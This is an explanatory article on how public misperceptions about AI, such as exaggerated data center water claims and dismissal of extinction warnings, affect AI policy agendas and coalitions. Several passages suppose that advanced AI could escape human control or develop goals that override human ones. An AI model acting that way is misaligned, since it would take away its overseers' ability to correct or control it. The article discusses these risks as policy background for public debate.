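# Public misperceptions about AI's harms and their effect on AI policy coalitions

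## What counts as a misperception, and how public worries reach the political agenda

Public misperceptions about AI's harms are mistaken beliefs, held with some confidence, about what AI does or could do to people and their surroundings. People may exaggerate a harm, for example by overstating how much water a chatbot uses, or underestimate a danger, for example by dismissing every warning of an AI catastrophe as company marketing. Researchers and campaigners disagree about how these beliefs affect which worries about AI get political attention and which groups back the same law. Most of the evidence comes from the United States.

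An American family might refuse to use a chatbot because of its water use. Congress, meanwhile, has passed no comprehensive AI law and has barely begun to legislate on the chance that AI could one day kill people on a vast scale. The family's worry may hinder legislation on that danger if it uses up the limited concern that voters and politicians have for AI, or help it if people who come to distrust AI over water go on to ask what else the technology might do.

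The Understanding AI newsletter article *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes two real gatherings that show much the same contrast as the family illustration. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents, to oppose a billion-dollar data center reportedly meant for Meta. More than a hundred of them spoke, and almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. Six months later, 200 people in San Francisco attended what was then the largest AI safety protest in American history. The comparison is rough, since people turn out to oppose all sorts of construction near their homes.

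A data center is a large building or group of buildings that houses the computers AI runs on. It needs a great deal of electricity, and often water for cooling, so disputes with neighbors are usually about planning and its effects on utility bills, wells and farmland. Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that AI causes mass death or comparable damage, and existential risk is the part of it that threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Most of this concern is about advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and their successors. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) summarizes the fear as being that such systems could escape human control as they improve. It contrasts this with harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography.

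### Misperception, ignorance and disagreement

*Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship* (Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes uninformed people, who have no belief about a fact, from misinformed people, who firmly hold a wrong one. For decades, political scientists had sorted citizens only into the informed and the uninformed. Uninformed people presumably guess, so their errors cancel out when a pollster adds up the answers, but misinformed people may all make the same mistake, which shifts public opinion as a whole away from where it would be if they knew the facts. Misinformed people are also the most likely to resist correction.

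To find out how common such errors were, Kuklinski and colleagues surveyed 1,160 Illinois residents by telephone about welfare. One randomly chosen group of about 300 took a multiple-choice quiz on six basic facts and rated their confidence in each answer. Of those who gave an answer, 90% were wrong about welfare's share of the federal budget, which was then about 1%. Only 3% of respondents got more than half of the six facts right. Even when the researchers accepted near misses, nearly two-thirds still grossly overestimated the budget share. On most of the items, the errors also tended to make welfare seem bigger and more generous than it was.

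In the case of AI, someone who has never thought about how a data center cools its machines is uninformed, while someone who is sure that the country's data centers use more water than its farms is misinformed. The two can be hard to tell apart in an ordinary poll, because people often guess at factual questions and few surveys ask how confident they are. In *Facts and Myths about Misperceptions* (2020), the political scientist Brendan Nyhan cites research in which people who gave wrong answers often marked them as guesses. The share of wrong answers in a poll about AI may therefore overstate how many people hold misperceptions.

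Definitions of misperception differ slightly. Nyhan includes both demonstrably false beliefs and beliefs that lack convincing and systematic evidence. In *The Nature and Origins of Misperceptions*, Flynn, Nyhan and Reifler judge beliefs against the best evidence in the public domain, and add that people often hold misperceptions with great certainty. A workable definition that combines the two is a belief, held with some confidence, that conflicts with the best available evidence.

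Differences in values are not misperceptions. A resident who knows exactly how much water a proposed data center would take, and still thinks a dry county should not use it for chatbots, has made no factual mistake. The same is true of someone who accepts that advanced AI carries some risk of disaster and thinks the benefits are worth it.

Misperceptions are harder to identify on questions that divide experts. Nyhan concedes that deciding what counts as a misperception takes judgment, and contrasts the human role in climate change, where the evidence is very strong, with the effects of diet on health, where it is much less certain. The probability of an AI catastrophe is more like the diet question, and probably even less certain, because nobody can run a trial to measure it. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI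 leads to outcomes such as human extinction at 5%. Someone who says 1% or 20% disagrees with that estimate but doesn't contradict any measurement. People can still be plainly wrong about what experts think, for example if they are certain that experts agree on doom or that no serious scientist worries about extinction. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, do worry about it.

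So people can err by overstating a harm or by dismissing one, and the same person can easily do both. Flynn and colleagues argue that political misperceptions usually come from directionally motivated reasoning, the habit of accepting facts that suit a conclusion one already favors. Somebody who dislikes technology companies has a reason to believe the worst about their water use, and also a reason to dismiss extinction warnings as the companies boasting about their products. On this view, the dislike leads to the false beliefs, so correcting those beliefs may not change people's politics.

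Sometimes a false claim seems to change the law. In August 2009 Sarah Palin, the former vice-presidential candidate, wrote on Facebook that Barack Obama's health reform would create a "death panel" to judge who deserved care. Within two weeks, according to Nyhan, 86% of Americans had heard the claim and three in ten believed it. Legislators then removed a clause, previously supported by both parties, that would have had Medicare pay for voluntary conversations with doctors about end-of-life care. The government restored the provision only in 2015, by regulation. Nyhan cautions against concluding too much, since nobody can observe the same debate without the myth, and opponents might have found another one. The claim had its effect even though 70% of the public did not say they believed it, largely by turning an uncontroversial clause into a national controversy.

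### How a worry gets onto the agenda

In political science, an agenda is the short list of issues that the public, the media or a legislature is paying attention to at a given time. Modern research on how issues get onto it starts with a study by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, begun during the 1968 US presidential campaign and published in 1972. According to *Agenda Setting Theory*, a Montgomery College textbook chapter, they compared how prominent issues were in the news with which issues the public thought important. They concluded that heavy coverage raises an issue's salience, meaning how readily it comes to mind and how much it counts when people judge policies or candidates. They liked to quote the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

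A match between coverage and opinion does not by itself show which one moved the other, since editors also follow their readers. But if the theory is even roughly right, a false story about AI's water use can matter without persuading anyone, because a reader who doubts the number may still come away thinking that water is the thing to ask about when AI comes up. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe how the research later expanded from the salience of whole issues to include the salience of their attributes. This matters for AI because its use of water and power can move up the agenda while the possibility that it could cause a catastrophe does not.

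In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk asked why some conditions become public problems and others, perhaps just as bad, do not. They treated public attention as a scarce resource. Each arena in which people discuss problems, such as a newspaper or a legislature, has a limited "carrying capacity", and problems compete for places in it. Problems that can sustain drama do better. Capacity is limited because arenas have only so much prime space and time, and because their audiences have limited time, money and "surplus compassion" (quoted in *Junk News Bubbles*, 2020). *Junk News Bubbles*, which models attention on the internet, keeps a fixed carrying capacity because readers can take in only so many stories, even though a website can hold any number.

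People appeal to this theory when they say that concern about AI's water use crowds out concern about catastrophe. But Hilgartner and Bosk also described arenas as linked, so that attention to a problem in one can increase attention to it in another and make the problem grow. The model alone does not show whether two worries about the same technology compete for attention or become parts of one growing problem.

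John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) dealt with the next step, how a public problem becomes government business. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes the framework as three streams that run more or less independently: the problems competing for policymakers' attention, the policy ideas that specialists inside and outside government have developed, and the politics of the moment, including the national mood. An issue gets onto the agenda when somebody joins the three streams during a "policy window", which is often brief. Kingdon called the people who put time and money into joining them policy entrepreneurs.

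Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez attempted something like this in March 2026, when they introduced a bill to ban data center construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. The ban addresses a local problem that already had voters' attention, and the condition ties it to much wider worries, including what Sanders called "our very survival as human beings". DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge critics' complaint that scholars use the vocabulary of Kingdon's framework without agreeing on its definitions. The framework is probably more useful for describing such a maneuver than for predicting whether it will work.

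Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium, which they review with James True in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006), starts from the observation that most policies barely change for years and then change a great deal at once. Governments, like people, have limited attention, so they leave most issues to small communities of specialists, which can work on thousands of subjects at the same time and make minor adjustments. Congress and the president can take up only a few high-profile issues at a time, and major change tends to come when an issue reaches them.

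An issue often escapes specialists' control when the image of the policy changes. While Americans associated civilian nuclear power with economic progress and technical expertise, its specialists kept control. Once opponents had linked it to danger and environmental damage, that control began to collapse. Policy can then change quickly, as federal crime policy did. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say that nobody can tell which of the three trends came first, because each fed the others.

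An issue that reaches the agenda may still never become law. Baumgartner and colleagues report that laws and budgets change in sharper bursts than hearings, news coverage or new bills, because American institutions delay action until a lot of pressure has built. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, likewise treats adoption as a separate stage at which many ideas fail.

### Where worries can compete

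Issues can compete at three levels, and much of the argument about AI comes from mixing them up. The first is a person's own concern, which has no obvious fixed total, and a person can become more worried about two things at once. The second is each issue's share of public attention, for instance in the news. Shares add up to 100%, so one can rise only if another falls. The third is legislative time, the days that a committee or a chamber can give to a subject. The calendar largely fixes this time, though a single bill can deal with more than one worry.

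An invented example shows how far the levels can diverge. A pollster interviews 1,000 people in each of two years, newspapers cover only two AI harms, and a legislative committee sets aside ten days a year for AI.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People very worried about data centers' water use | 200 | 450 |
| People very worried about an AI catastrophe | 100 | 150 |
| News stories about water use | 60 | 240 |
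| News stories about catastrophe | 40 | 60 |
| Catastrophe's share of the stories | 40% | 20% |
| Committee days on water use | 6 | 8 |
| Committee days on catastrophe | 4 | 2 |

A campaigner who thinks that local fights help can truthfully report that worry about catastrophe and coverage of it both rose by half, while an opponent can truthfully report that catastrophe's share of the coverage halved and that the committee spent half as many days on it.

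Neither set of figures establishes causation. Crowding out means that one issue loses attention or support because another gains it, and mobilization means that concern about one AI harm leads people to care about others or act on them. Telling them apart requires knowing what would have happened without the fight over water. If newspapers would otherwise have run 90 stories about catastrophe in the second year, the fight crowded out 30 of them, even though the count went up. If they would have run only 45, the fight led to 15 more, even though the share went down.

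*Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (2026) followed the same users of the social network Bluesky as a new geopolitical conflict broke out. Some topics lost attention to the crisis while others gained attention along with it, and part of the apparent shift came from a change in who was posting. A count of posts or articles about AI could mislead in the same way if newcomers angry about a local data center join the conversation while people worried about catastrophe keep posting. Evidence from one level, such as individual opinion, also carries over poorly to the next. Survey experiments like those of Hoes and Gilardi can show how a headline affects a reader's concern, but not how a year of headlines affects which issues a committee takes up.

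### The three positions

People who want to correct exaggerated claims about AI's water use argue that the claims use up scarce attention and the credibility of AI's critics on a small problem, leaving less for a far larger one. Those who would rather build on local harms reply that residents fighting a data center over water and power bills have already started to demand a say over AI, and may later support laws against its worst dangers. A third camp argues that extinction warnings are the real distraction, and that they benefit technology companies by drawing attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi call this argument the "distraction hypothesis".

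## The case for correcting false claims about AI's resource use

People who want to correct exaggerated claims about AI's water and electricity use disagree about AI itself. Some fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and think the exaggerations make it harder to prevent one. Others want companies to build more data centers, and think voters would support this if they knew the facts.

The best-known person correcting these claims is Andy Masley, who in late 2025 was running an effective altruism organization in Washington, D.C. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and many of them rank advanced AI among the world's biggest risks. Masley's most famous correction, described in Undark (2025), which republished a WIRED story by Molly Taft, concerned the bestseller *Empire of AI*. In the book, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a Google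 data center proposed near Santiago, Chile, could need over a thousand times as much water as the local town's whole population. A confusion over units had made the figure about a thousand times too high, and Hao publicly thanked Masley for pointing it out.

In *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), a podcast interview, Masley says he started writing because people at parties scolded him for using ChatGPT. They told him that a prompt used as much energy as ten Google searches, which he thought was a trivial amount.

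### Masley's argument from AI safety

Masley fears advanced AI, but in a 2026 essay he explains why he doesn't simply side with people who are angry at data centers. He thinks machines will probably be able to do most of what human minds do within his lifetime. People could then use them as weapons or to lock in a totalitarian world government, or the machines could develop goals of their own and override ours. Even so, he suspects that the backlash against data centers is neutral to somewhat harmful for safety, although it makes AI unpopular.

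In a companion post on why people oppose data centers, Masley complains that commentators across the political spectrum attribute the anger to whatever they were already worried about. If Americans were using data centers to punish technology companies, he argues, they would also dislike the companies and fight their other buildings, yet they view Amazon favorably and are happy to have its warehouses nearby. If they were reacting to AI, more of them would say so when pollsters ask for their reasons. He thinks years of news stories about water, electricity and bills explain the anger better, though he admits that this conclusion suits him because he spends his time arguing about those subjects. If he is right, a town that blocks a data center has not asked for laws on advanced AI, and its residents may never want any.

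Some critics consider AI dangerous because it is very capable, and others because it is stupid. Masley thinks that belief in a terrible environmental cost pushes people towards calling AI stupid, because it is hard to see a prompt as both outrageously wasteful and very powerful. A family that avoids chatbots because of their water use also doesn't see how quickly the models improve, which he considers the easiest argument for taking the risks seriously. His evidence that people connect waste with uselessness is his own experience of talking to them. The two beliefs don't have to go together, since people consider fighter jets dangerous even though they burn a great deal of fuel.

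Masley then discusses data center moratoria, which are temporary legal bans on approving or building data centers. Companies use data centers to train new models and to run finished ones. They train the most capable models, where most of the dangerous abilities appear, at perhaps a dozen sites, and as far as he knows no local ban has stopped any of them. A company that one county turns away can usually find another. So he expects state and local bans to make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary people while delaying the most capable models by hours at most. The public would then know even less about what the models can do.

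A data center moratorium may still satisfy voters who want action on AI. Masley fears that voters would see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on AI than one who wants heavy regulation of AI companies to prevent a catastrophe. Once a politician has credit for "doing something about AI" by backing a moratorium, a later proposal to regulate the models themselves may seem like an unnecessary second AI bill. The moratorium would then crowd out other AI laws by giving politicians less reason to pass them, even if they had time to. Masley's evidence is commentary that already treats moratoria as the toughest position. He doesn't cite a bill that failed for this reason, and he grants that the public might get both a moratorium and regulation of the models.

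### The argument from trustworthiness

Masley's central argument is about credibility, and it doesn't depend on polls or on what moratoria achieve. People who warn about advanced AI ask the public to believe something that sounds like science fiction and that nobody can yet check, whereas anyone can check a claim about water. If they exaggerate the water claims, or let an exaggeration stand because it helps them, listeners have a good reason to discount their warnings too. Masley adds that people often suspect those with extreme beliefs of using those beliefs as an excuse to break ordinary rules, so anyone who holds such beliefs has to be especially careful to follow the rules, including the one against lying about simple statistics.

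Masley compares the situation with AI to the 1930s, when a person could have inferred from the discovery of the neutron that nuclear weapons were possible. If that person had used rhetorical tricks to spread one account of the danger, people with rival accounts would have done the same. By the time the weapons appeared, everyone would have been too attached to a side to adjust. He wants the debate about AI to stay open enough for people, himself included, to find out that they are wrong.

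He also worries about guilt by association. At a discussion in 2025, a panelist asked whether effective altruists were "just hopping on the AI bandwagon". The question pained him because he had worried about AI since 2016 and had endured a lot of scorn for it. He thinks publicly rejecting bogus claims is one way to show that fear of advanced AI is not part of a general dislike of chatbots.

These are strong reasons not to repeat a false statistic, but weaker reasons to spend years correcting other people's. Masley says that no AI safety group he knows of recruits people with the water claims, and that most will patiently explain the errors if asked. A group could do only that, keep its reputation for honesty and spend the rest of its time on other work. The case for doing more depends on whether outsiders treat the two kinds of worry as one, and his main evidence that they do is the panelist.

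False arguments also affect who joins a movement. Masley thinks AI safety requires judgment under extreme uncertainty, and expects a movement that recruits with bad statistics to attract people who don't check statistics. He doesn't want to shun anyone who once believed the numbers, since people change their minds. How much this matters probably depends on what the recruits will do. A senator who needs votes for a bill can get by with supporters who reason carelessly, but the people working out what the bill should require have to reason carefully.

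Masley calls all of this speculative and says he could be "drastically wrong". The possibility he describes most specifically is that the local fights build up to a national moratorium, combined with strict export controls to limit China's ability to catch up. He thinks that combination could be good policy. This is a large concession, because the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would impose a national ban. He therefore disagrees with people who welcome the local fights partly about how far those fights will go.

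*The American people really hate data centers*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a writer who also worries about existential risk, shows why the export controls matter. It argues that people who support the backlash for safety reasons are wrong "even on their own terms", because stopping construction in America would mostly move it abroad, for example to the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia.

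### The builders' case

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, makes some of the same corrections for different reasons. At an event in India in February 2026, he called claims about AI's water use "totally fake", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT water use claims are 'completely untrue'*, though he accepted that worry about AI's total energy use was "fair". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*, reports that he was answering a question about ChatGPT's water needs. Altman said that water had been an issue when "we" cooled data centers by evaporation, but that this practice had stopped. If he meant the whole industry, he overcorrected. Taft's story, published two months earlier, describes evaporation in cooling towers as a normal part of data center cooling.

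The Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) argues more fully that education would restore support. The center, an American policy organization, says that misinformation is driving the debate and that voters "move decisively toward support" once they have the facts. It urges the industry and the Trump administration to run a public education campaign. Its main evidence is that a third of the voters it polled said they became more supportive after learning that modern data centers recycle water. But a person can become more supportive and still be opposed. Masley himself had cited a similar survey result as a jump in support, and retracted the point after a reader explained what the number meant.

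The Rainey Center also reports that voters worry most about their electricity bills. It responds to that concern with a policy, President Trump's pledge that large technology companies will build their own power plants. So even on the builders' account, facts alone won't persuade everyone.

Conservative commentators tend to be harsher about the opponents. The Washington Examiner's *Panic! At the Data Center* blames the hostility mostly on "misinformation and social panic", and points to Loudoun County in Virginia, which has had many data centers for decades and is one of the wealthiest counties in the country. Loudoun is a fair counterexample to the claim that a data center ruins a place. But the new AI data centers are often far larger than the old ones, and Masley himself cites a real problem in Loudoun, the constant noise from gas turbines at one data center in Ashburn.

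The Mining Journal's *Beware the moral panic over AI data centers* (2026) takes the term "moral panic" from a 1972 book by Stanley Cohen. *The data center panic is built on distortions, myths, and lies* (Caruso, 2026) calls opposition to data centers a dangerous way to make policy. *Luddites are winning the data center debate* (Harsanyi, 2026) says the opposition's effective voices are the people who have long used "environmental apocalypticism" to stop modernization. *AI Companies Must Defend Themselves Against Backlash* (Murdock, 2026) says AI companies are partly to blame for the backlash because they haven't explained themselves.

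Others blame China. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that pro-AI groups accuse China-linked accounts of stirring up opposition on social media. *Debunking Data Center Myths*, from Garry's List, says a foreign-funded network is spreading the myths. Masley thinks the backlash is almost entirely domestic, and the LessWrong post also rejects the China theory. Garry's List acknowledges that families have real questions about water and bills. It proposes siting and cooling standards that protect local water, and wants data center companies to pay for their own power.

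### Where the two groups part

Like the builders, Masley speaks of a moral panic and thinks most communities would accept data centers if they knew the full costs and benefits. But they disagree about whether advanced AI poses severe risks, and therefore about why the public needs accurate information. Masley wants people to stop worrying about water partly so that they can think about what the models might do. The Rainey Center and Garry's List leave out catastrophic risk, though they don't deny it, and treat falling behind China as the main danger. Masley might support a national moratorium with export controls, but Garry's List says that Beijing wants nothing more than to slow America's AI buildout.

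Some people don't fit neatly into either group, so a person's view on building data centers is a poor guide to how dangerous they think AI is. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* reports that Altman has repeated his call for a new international body to govern AI safety. The LessWrong writer fears extinction but still wants more data centers in America.

### Whether accuracy pays

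A sympathetic commenter on Masley's essay found it hard to argue that public debate rewards honesty at all, since people make up stories about effective altruists regardless. The LessWrong post is even more pessimistic, saying that persuasion wins over only a few percent of people because the rest either don't believe the facts or had some other objection all along. It quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who heard "I don't believe them" in reply to claims about cooling systems, taxes and jobs.

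If that is right, it counts against Masley's claim that opponents are moved by their beliefs about water and bills, since such people should soften when they learn those beliefs are false. He explains that they think experts have already settled the matter, so they resist correction for the same reason they (rightly) resist arguments against vaccines. This is a bigger problem for the builders, because their plan requires voters to change their minds. The trustworthiness argument can succeed with a much smaller audience, such as the officials and researchers who will decide what to do about advanced AI. The commenter makes this point too, and says that effective altruists' record of honesty won at least one person over, though this testimony comes from someone already well disposed to them.

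### Whether corrections help the industry

Critics also accuse Masley of serving AI companies' interests. Ketan Joshi, who used to work in the Australian wind industry, notes in *The exact wrong lesson to learn from data centre infrasound fears* that Masley called the water issue "fake" and that Altman later used the same word. He adds that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cites Masley's posts instead of publishing its own energy and water figures. The shared word doesn't prove that Altman got it from Masley, but the industry does find Masley useful. Taft reports that an industry coalition approvingly shared one of his posts on energy prices.

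Benn Jordan made a popular video saying that data centers sicken people with infrasound, which is sound too low to hear. In *The altruists have arrived*, he accuses Masley of taking money to produce citations for lobbyists. Masley denies that the industry pays him. In *Contra Benn Jordan, data center (and all) sub-audible infrasound issues are fake*, he answers that readers don't have to trust him, only the researchers whose studies Jordan cites.

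That is a good reply to the charge of bias, but an honest correction can still help a lobbyist. Masley can respond that this help does very little harm to AI safety, because the projects that residents block are rarely the ones where companies train their most capable models. But that is no reassurance to someone who cares mainly about a town's air or water supply.

### Wrong numbers and sound grievances

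Joshi could find no errors in Masley's account of infrasound, but he objects that correcting such claims doesn't address why people adopt them. In Australia, he says, fears that inaudible noise from wind turbines caused illness spread where developers had already angered the neighbors. A friend of his who built a huge wind project and shared the proceeds generously met no opposition. Debunking and expensive government health studies didn't remove the cause of the fears, while better behavior by developers and an independent commissioner did much to weaken the campaigns. Much of this is one insider's recollection, and places where developers share money may differ in other ways. But it is a plausible account of how people can express a real grievance through a false claim, and Joshi doubts that AI companies will change enough to remove the grievance.

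The Chilean case fits his account fairly well. Even with Hao's figure corrected, Google had asked for more water for a single facility than all the town's residents used, during a drought that had lasted well over a decade. The company halted the project after a court told it to reconsider how climate change might affect the aquifer. Residents elsewhere often can't check the numbers. Taft recounts that in 2022 a city in Oregon fought a newspaper for months to avoid disclosing a Google data center's water use, calling it a trade secret. Gizmodo points out that nondisclosure agreements also typically prevent data center employees and business partners from speaking.

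Masley accepts that some complaints are valid. He says that Elon Musk's data center in Memphis added unacceptable air pollution to poor neighborhoods that already had too much. In *More Perfect Union videos are wildly deceptive on data center water use*, he says that Meta wronged residents through its construction work and that stricter rules should have prevented it. But he argues that a few bad cases among thousands of data centers do not justify stopping the rest. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* similarly argues that the industry has done some things that deserve criticism, but that wasting water is not one of them.

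Taft suggests that many people who never think about the water used to produce a burger are angry about AI's water use because they don't think AI is worth it, which is a disagreement about values. Masley doesn't object to people hating AI, but he wants them to argue for that openly. He compares those who don't to Catholic environmentalists who announce they have discovered that Protestant churches waste huge amounts of energy and water.

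## The case for building on concrete local harms

Masley wants people who hate AI to say so instead of talking about water. Campaigners who build on local harms think many residents already do, in one of the few places where anyone has to listen to them. They want people who fear a catastrophe to help those residents win, then widen the demand to cover the most capable models. Several independent arguments support this position.

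### Worries that reinforce each other

People who learn about a new harm from a technology don't usually conclude that its other dangers are smaller. A parent who reads that a company failed to stop its chatbot from harming a teenager will probably find it easier to believe that a company could lose control of a more powerful model. Economists would call these worries complements, because more of one goes with more of the other.

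The remedies for current harms and for catastrophic risks are also mostly compatible. Campaigners have to divide their money between them, and some fixes for today's models won't work on later ones, but a law against biased software rarely makes a catastrophe more likely. Remedies conflict more often when people fear different kinds of catastrophe. Someone who mainly fears that a government will use AI to seize power may oppose the central control that someone afraid of runaway AI wants.

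The Trump administration is an awkward exception to the idea that concern about local harms and concern about extinction reinforce each other. By some accounts in 2025, campaigns about bias had made the word "safety" so unwelcome there that officials were slow to listen to warnings about extinction. People can also accept the idea without supporting the movement against data centers. *The American people really hate data centers* argues that people fear extinction from AI for obvious and sensible reasons, but it still rejects the movement.

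### Starting with harms people can picture

Warnings of extinction moved Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues to act, but they argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that such warnings won't move most people. When the public cares little about an issue, they say, lobbyists and officials decide it, and the technology lobby is powerful in America. Only public pressure can change that. Yet three years of prominent warnings, including the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, have produced headlines but no mass movement.

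They offer three explanations. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, and according to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes them hold more tightly to their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. People also underestimate exponential growth, which is central to warnings about AI that speeds up its own improvement. Few would guess that something that doubles every month grows to about 4,000 times its original size in a year. Finally, people engage most easily with things that relate to their own lives, and they have seen AI takeovers only in films.

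Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they infer all this from research in other fields, without direct experiments on AI. They also discuss an apparent counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected both public opinion and policy. They attribute its effect to audiences having seen pictures of Hiroshima and, in many cases, remembering the bombing of cities in the Second World War. But nuclear war should have triggered the avoidance of death just as strongly as AI does. If their explanation is right, the lack of a familiar example probably matters more than the fear of dying, and a serious AI accident could change how people hear the warnings.

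Extinction warnings can also reach smaller audiences. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive ability. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). One of them, a Google DeepMind engineer, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

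For the general public, Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with jobs and children, the themes that did best in their message tests on Americans. They suggest that anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead legislators to require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against more serious dangers from advanced AI. The paper cites environmental policy as a precedent, since separate concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy security eventually became one agenda, but it calls the analogy "a heuristic, not a prediction".

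These findings support starting with something concrete, but not with data centers in particular, which were not among the six themes tested. A campaign about chatbots and children might be a better starting point than one about cooling water.

### A place to bargain

The case for focusing on data centers is that citizens have a way to oppose them. Anyone can attend a zoning meeting, while almost nobody outside OpenAI has a say in what it trains next. Taylor and Levin (2026), in *The fight against AI datacenters isn’t just about tech*, call data centers a "choke point" and argue that disruptive protest gives leverage to people without money or political connections. They quote the antitrust expert Zephyr Teachout: "If you want democratic governance of AI, block datacenters." Campaigns against the sites also bring together people who disagree about most of politics. Taylor and Levin, organizers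 who have seen these campaigns up close, found participants worried about jobs, deepfakes and corporate power as well as utility bills.

Taylor and Levin report that local opposition blocked or stalled about 48 projects, worth an estimated $156 billion, in 2025. Spotlight PA (2026), a Pennsylvania news organization, reports at least 75, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Both counts include stalled projects, which may still go ahead.

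Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) describes a moratorium as leverage for democratic control of AI, not as the end goal. Sen. Bernie Sanders uses the issue in much the same way. In a February 2026 statement from his office, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, he agrees with local officials about land, water and electricity costs, then gives further reasons for a ban, including the loss of tens of millions of jobs and experts' fear that AI could escape human control. A month later, he said of the national bill, "A moratorium will give us time," according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*.

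A threatened national ban can be useful even if it never passes, because companies that think it might pass have a reason to accept rules they would otherwise fight. Brad Carson, a former congressman, runs Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the White House was taking a risk by betting on limited regulation: "If they don't get that, plan B is Bernie at the moment."

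In *The data center bankshot*, Dave Karpf expects local opposition to data centers to work through the financial markets. Energy use wouldn't make his top ten worries about AI, but he thinks Congress won't act, while state and local representatives might listen. He compares zoning to copyright law, which victims of deepfake pornography use because platforms respond faster to copyright complaints than to harassment complaints. In his account, local fights slow construction, investors stop believing that the AI future is inevitable, the bubble bursts, and the companies lose much of their political power. Each step is uncertain. The allies might also split afterwards, since Karpf thinks the companies promise far more than they can deliver, while people who fear advanced AI worry that the companies will deliver it.

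Commentators disagree about how much bargaining power residents have. Karpf says the industry doesn't know how to handle the opposition. Masley observes that the big AI companies spend little on countering it, which suggests to him that they aren't very worried. Towns are also limited in what they can bargain for. A county can refuse permission for one site, and the developer can offer cheaper power or quieter fans in return, but neither of them controls how a company tests its models. Local power affects advanced AI only if somebody combines many such refusals into a state or national demand.

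Even some people who want democratic control of AI doubt that this will happen. In Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), the academic Holly Buck calls blocking data centers "a tempting shortcut". Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), applaud the local debates but worry that they obscure AI companies' power over politics and the economy. Taylor and Levin, in their reply to Buck, argue that such critics never explain which other channels would work, and that executives with direct access to the president have no need to negotiate until somebody blocks them.

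### Present harms as a cause of later ones

Another argument for addressing present harms, even for someone who cares only about catastrophe, is that they make one more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, borrow the idea of a risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor raises the probability that something else will destroy humanity, or weakens people's ability to respond, even though it might not destroy humanity itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push countries to develop or use nuclear or biological weapons.

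Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways existing AI could contribute to a catastrophe. The systems that choose what people see on social media can increase polarization, which makes legislators less willing to compromise and so less able to pass laws against severe dangers. False information erodes trust in government, and a country whose citizens distrust health officials will cope worse with the next pandemic. Rich technology companies can lobby against regulation. A race between countries or companies rewards those who skimp on safety, and if they are still skimping when somebody builds a system with human-level general intelligence, the result could be catastrophic.

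The paper proposes these paths as a hypothesis and doesn't estimate how much any of them adds to the danger. Most also have little to do with what residents say about data centers. The paper includes carbon emissions from training models because they contribute to climate change, but noise and dry wells don't obviously raise the risk of extinction. Secrecy about data centers fits the hypothesis better. Taylor and Levin cite an attendee's account of a 2025 industry conference where panelists suggested using shell companies to avoid scrutiny and keeping protesters out of sight. If companies learn to get around town councils this way, they may weaken the kind of institution that would later have to restrain them.

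Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also give a reason to be cautious about campaigning on present harms. They note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, some writers warned that the emergency was drawing attention away from slower dangers such as climate change and nuclear proliferation. A present harm can therefore both raise catastrophic risk and distract people from it.

### Real harms and useful falsehoods

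All these arguments can be made with true claims. An honest campaign would cite higher bills, noise and pollution where they occur, and drop claims that turn out to be wrong, even if those claims attract supporters.

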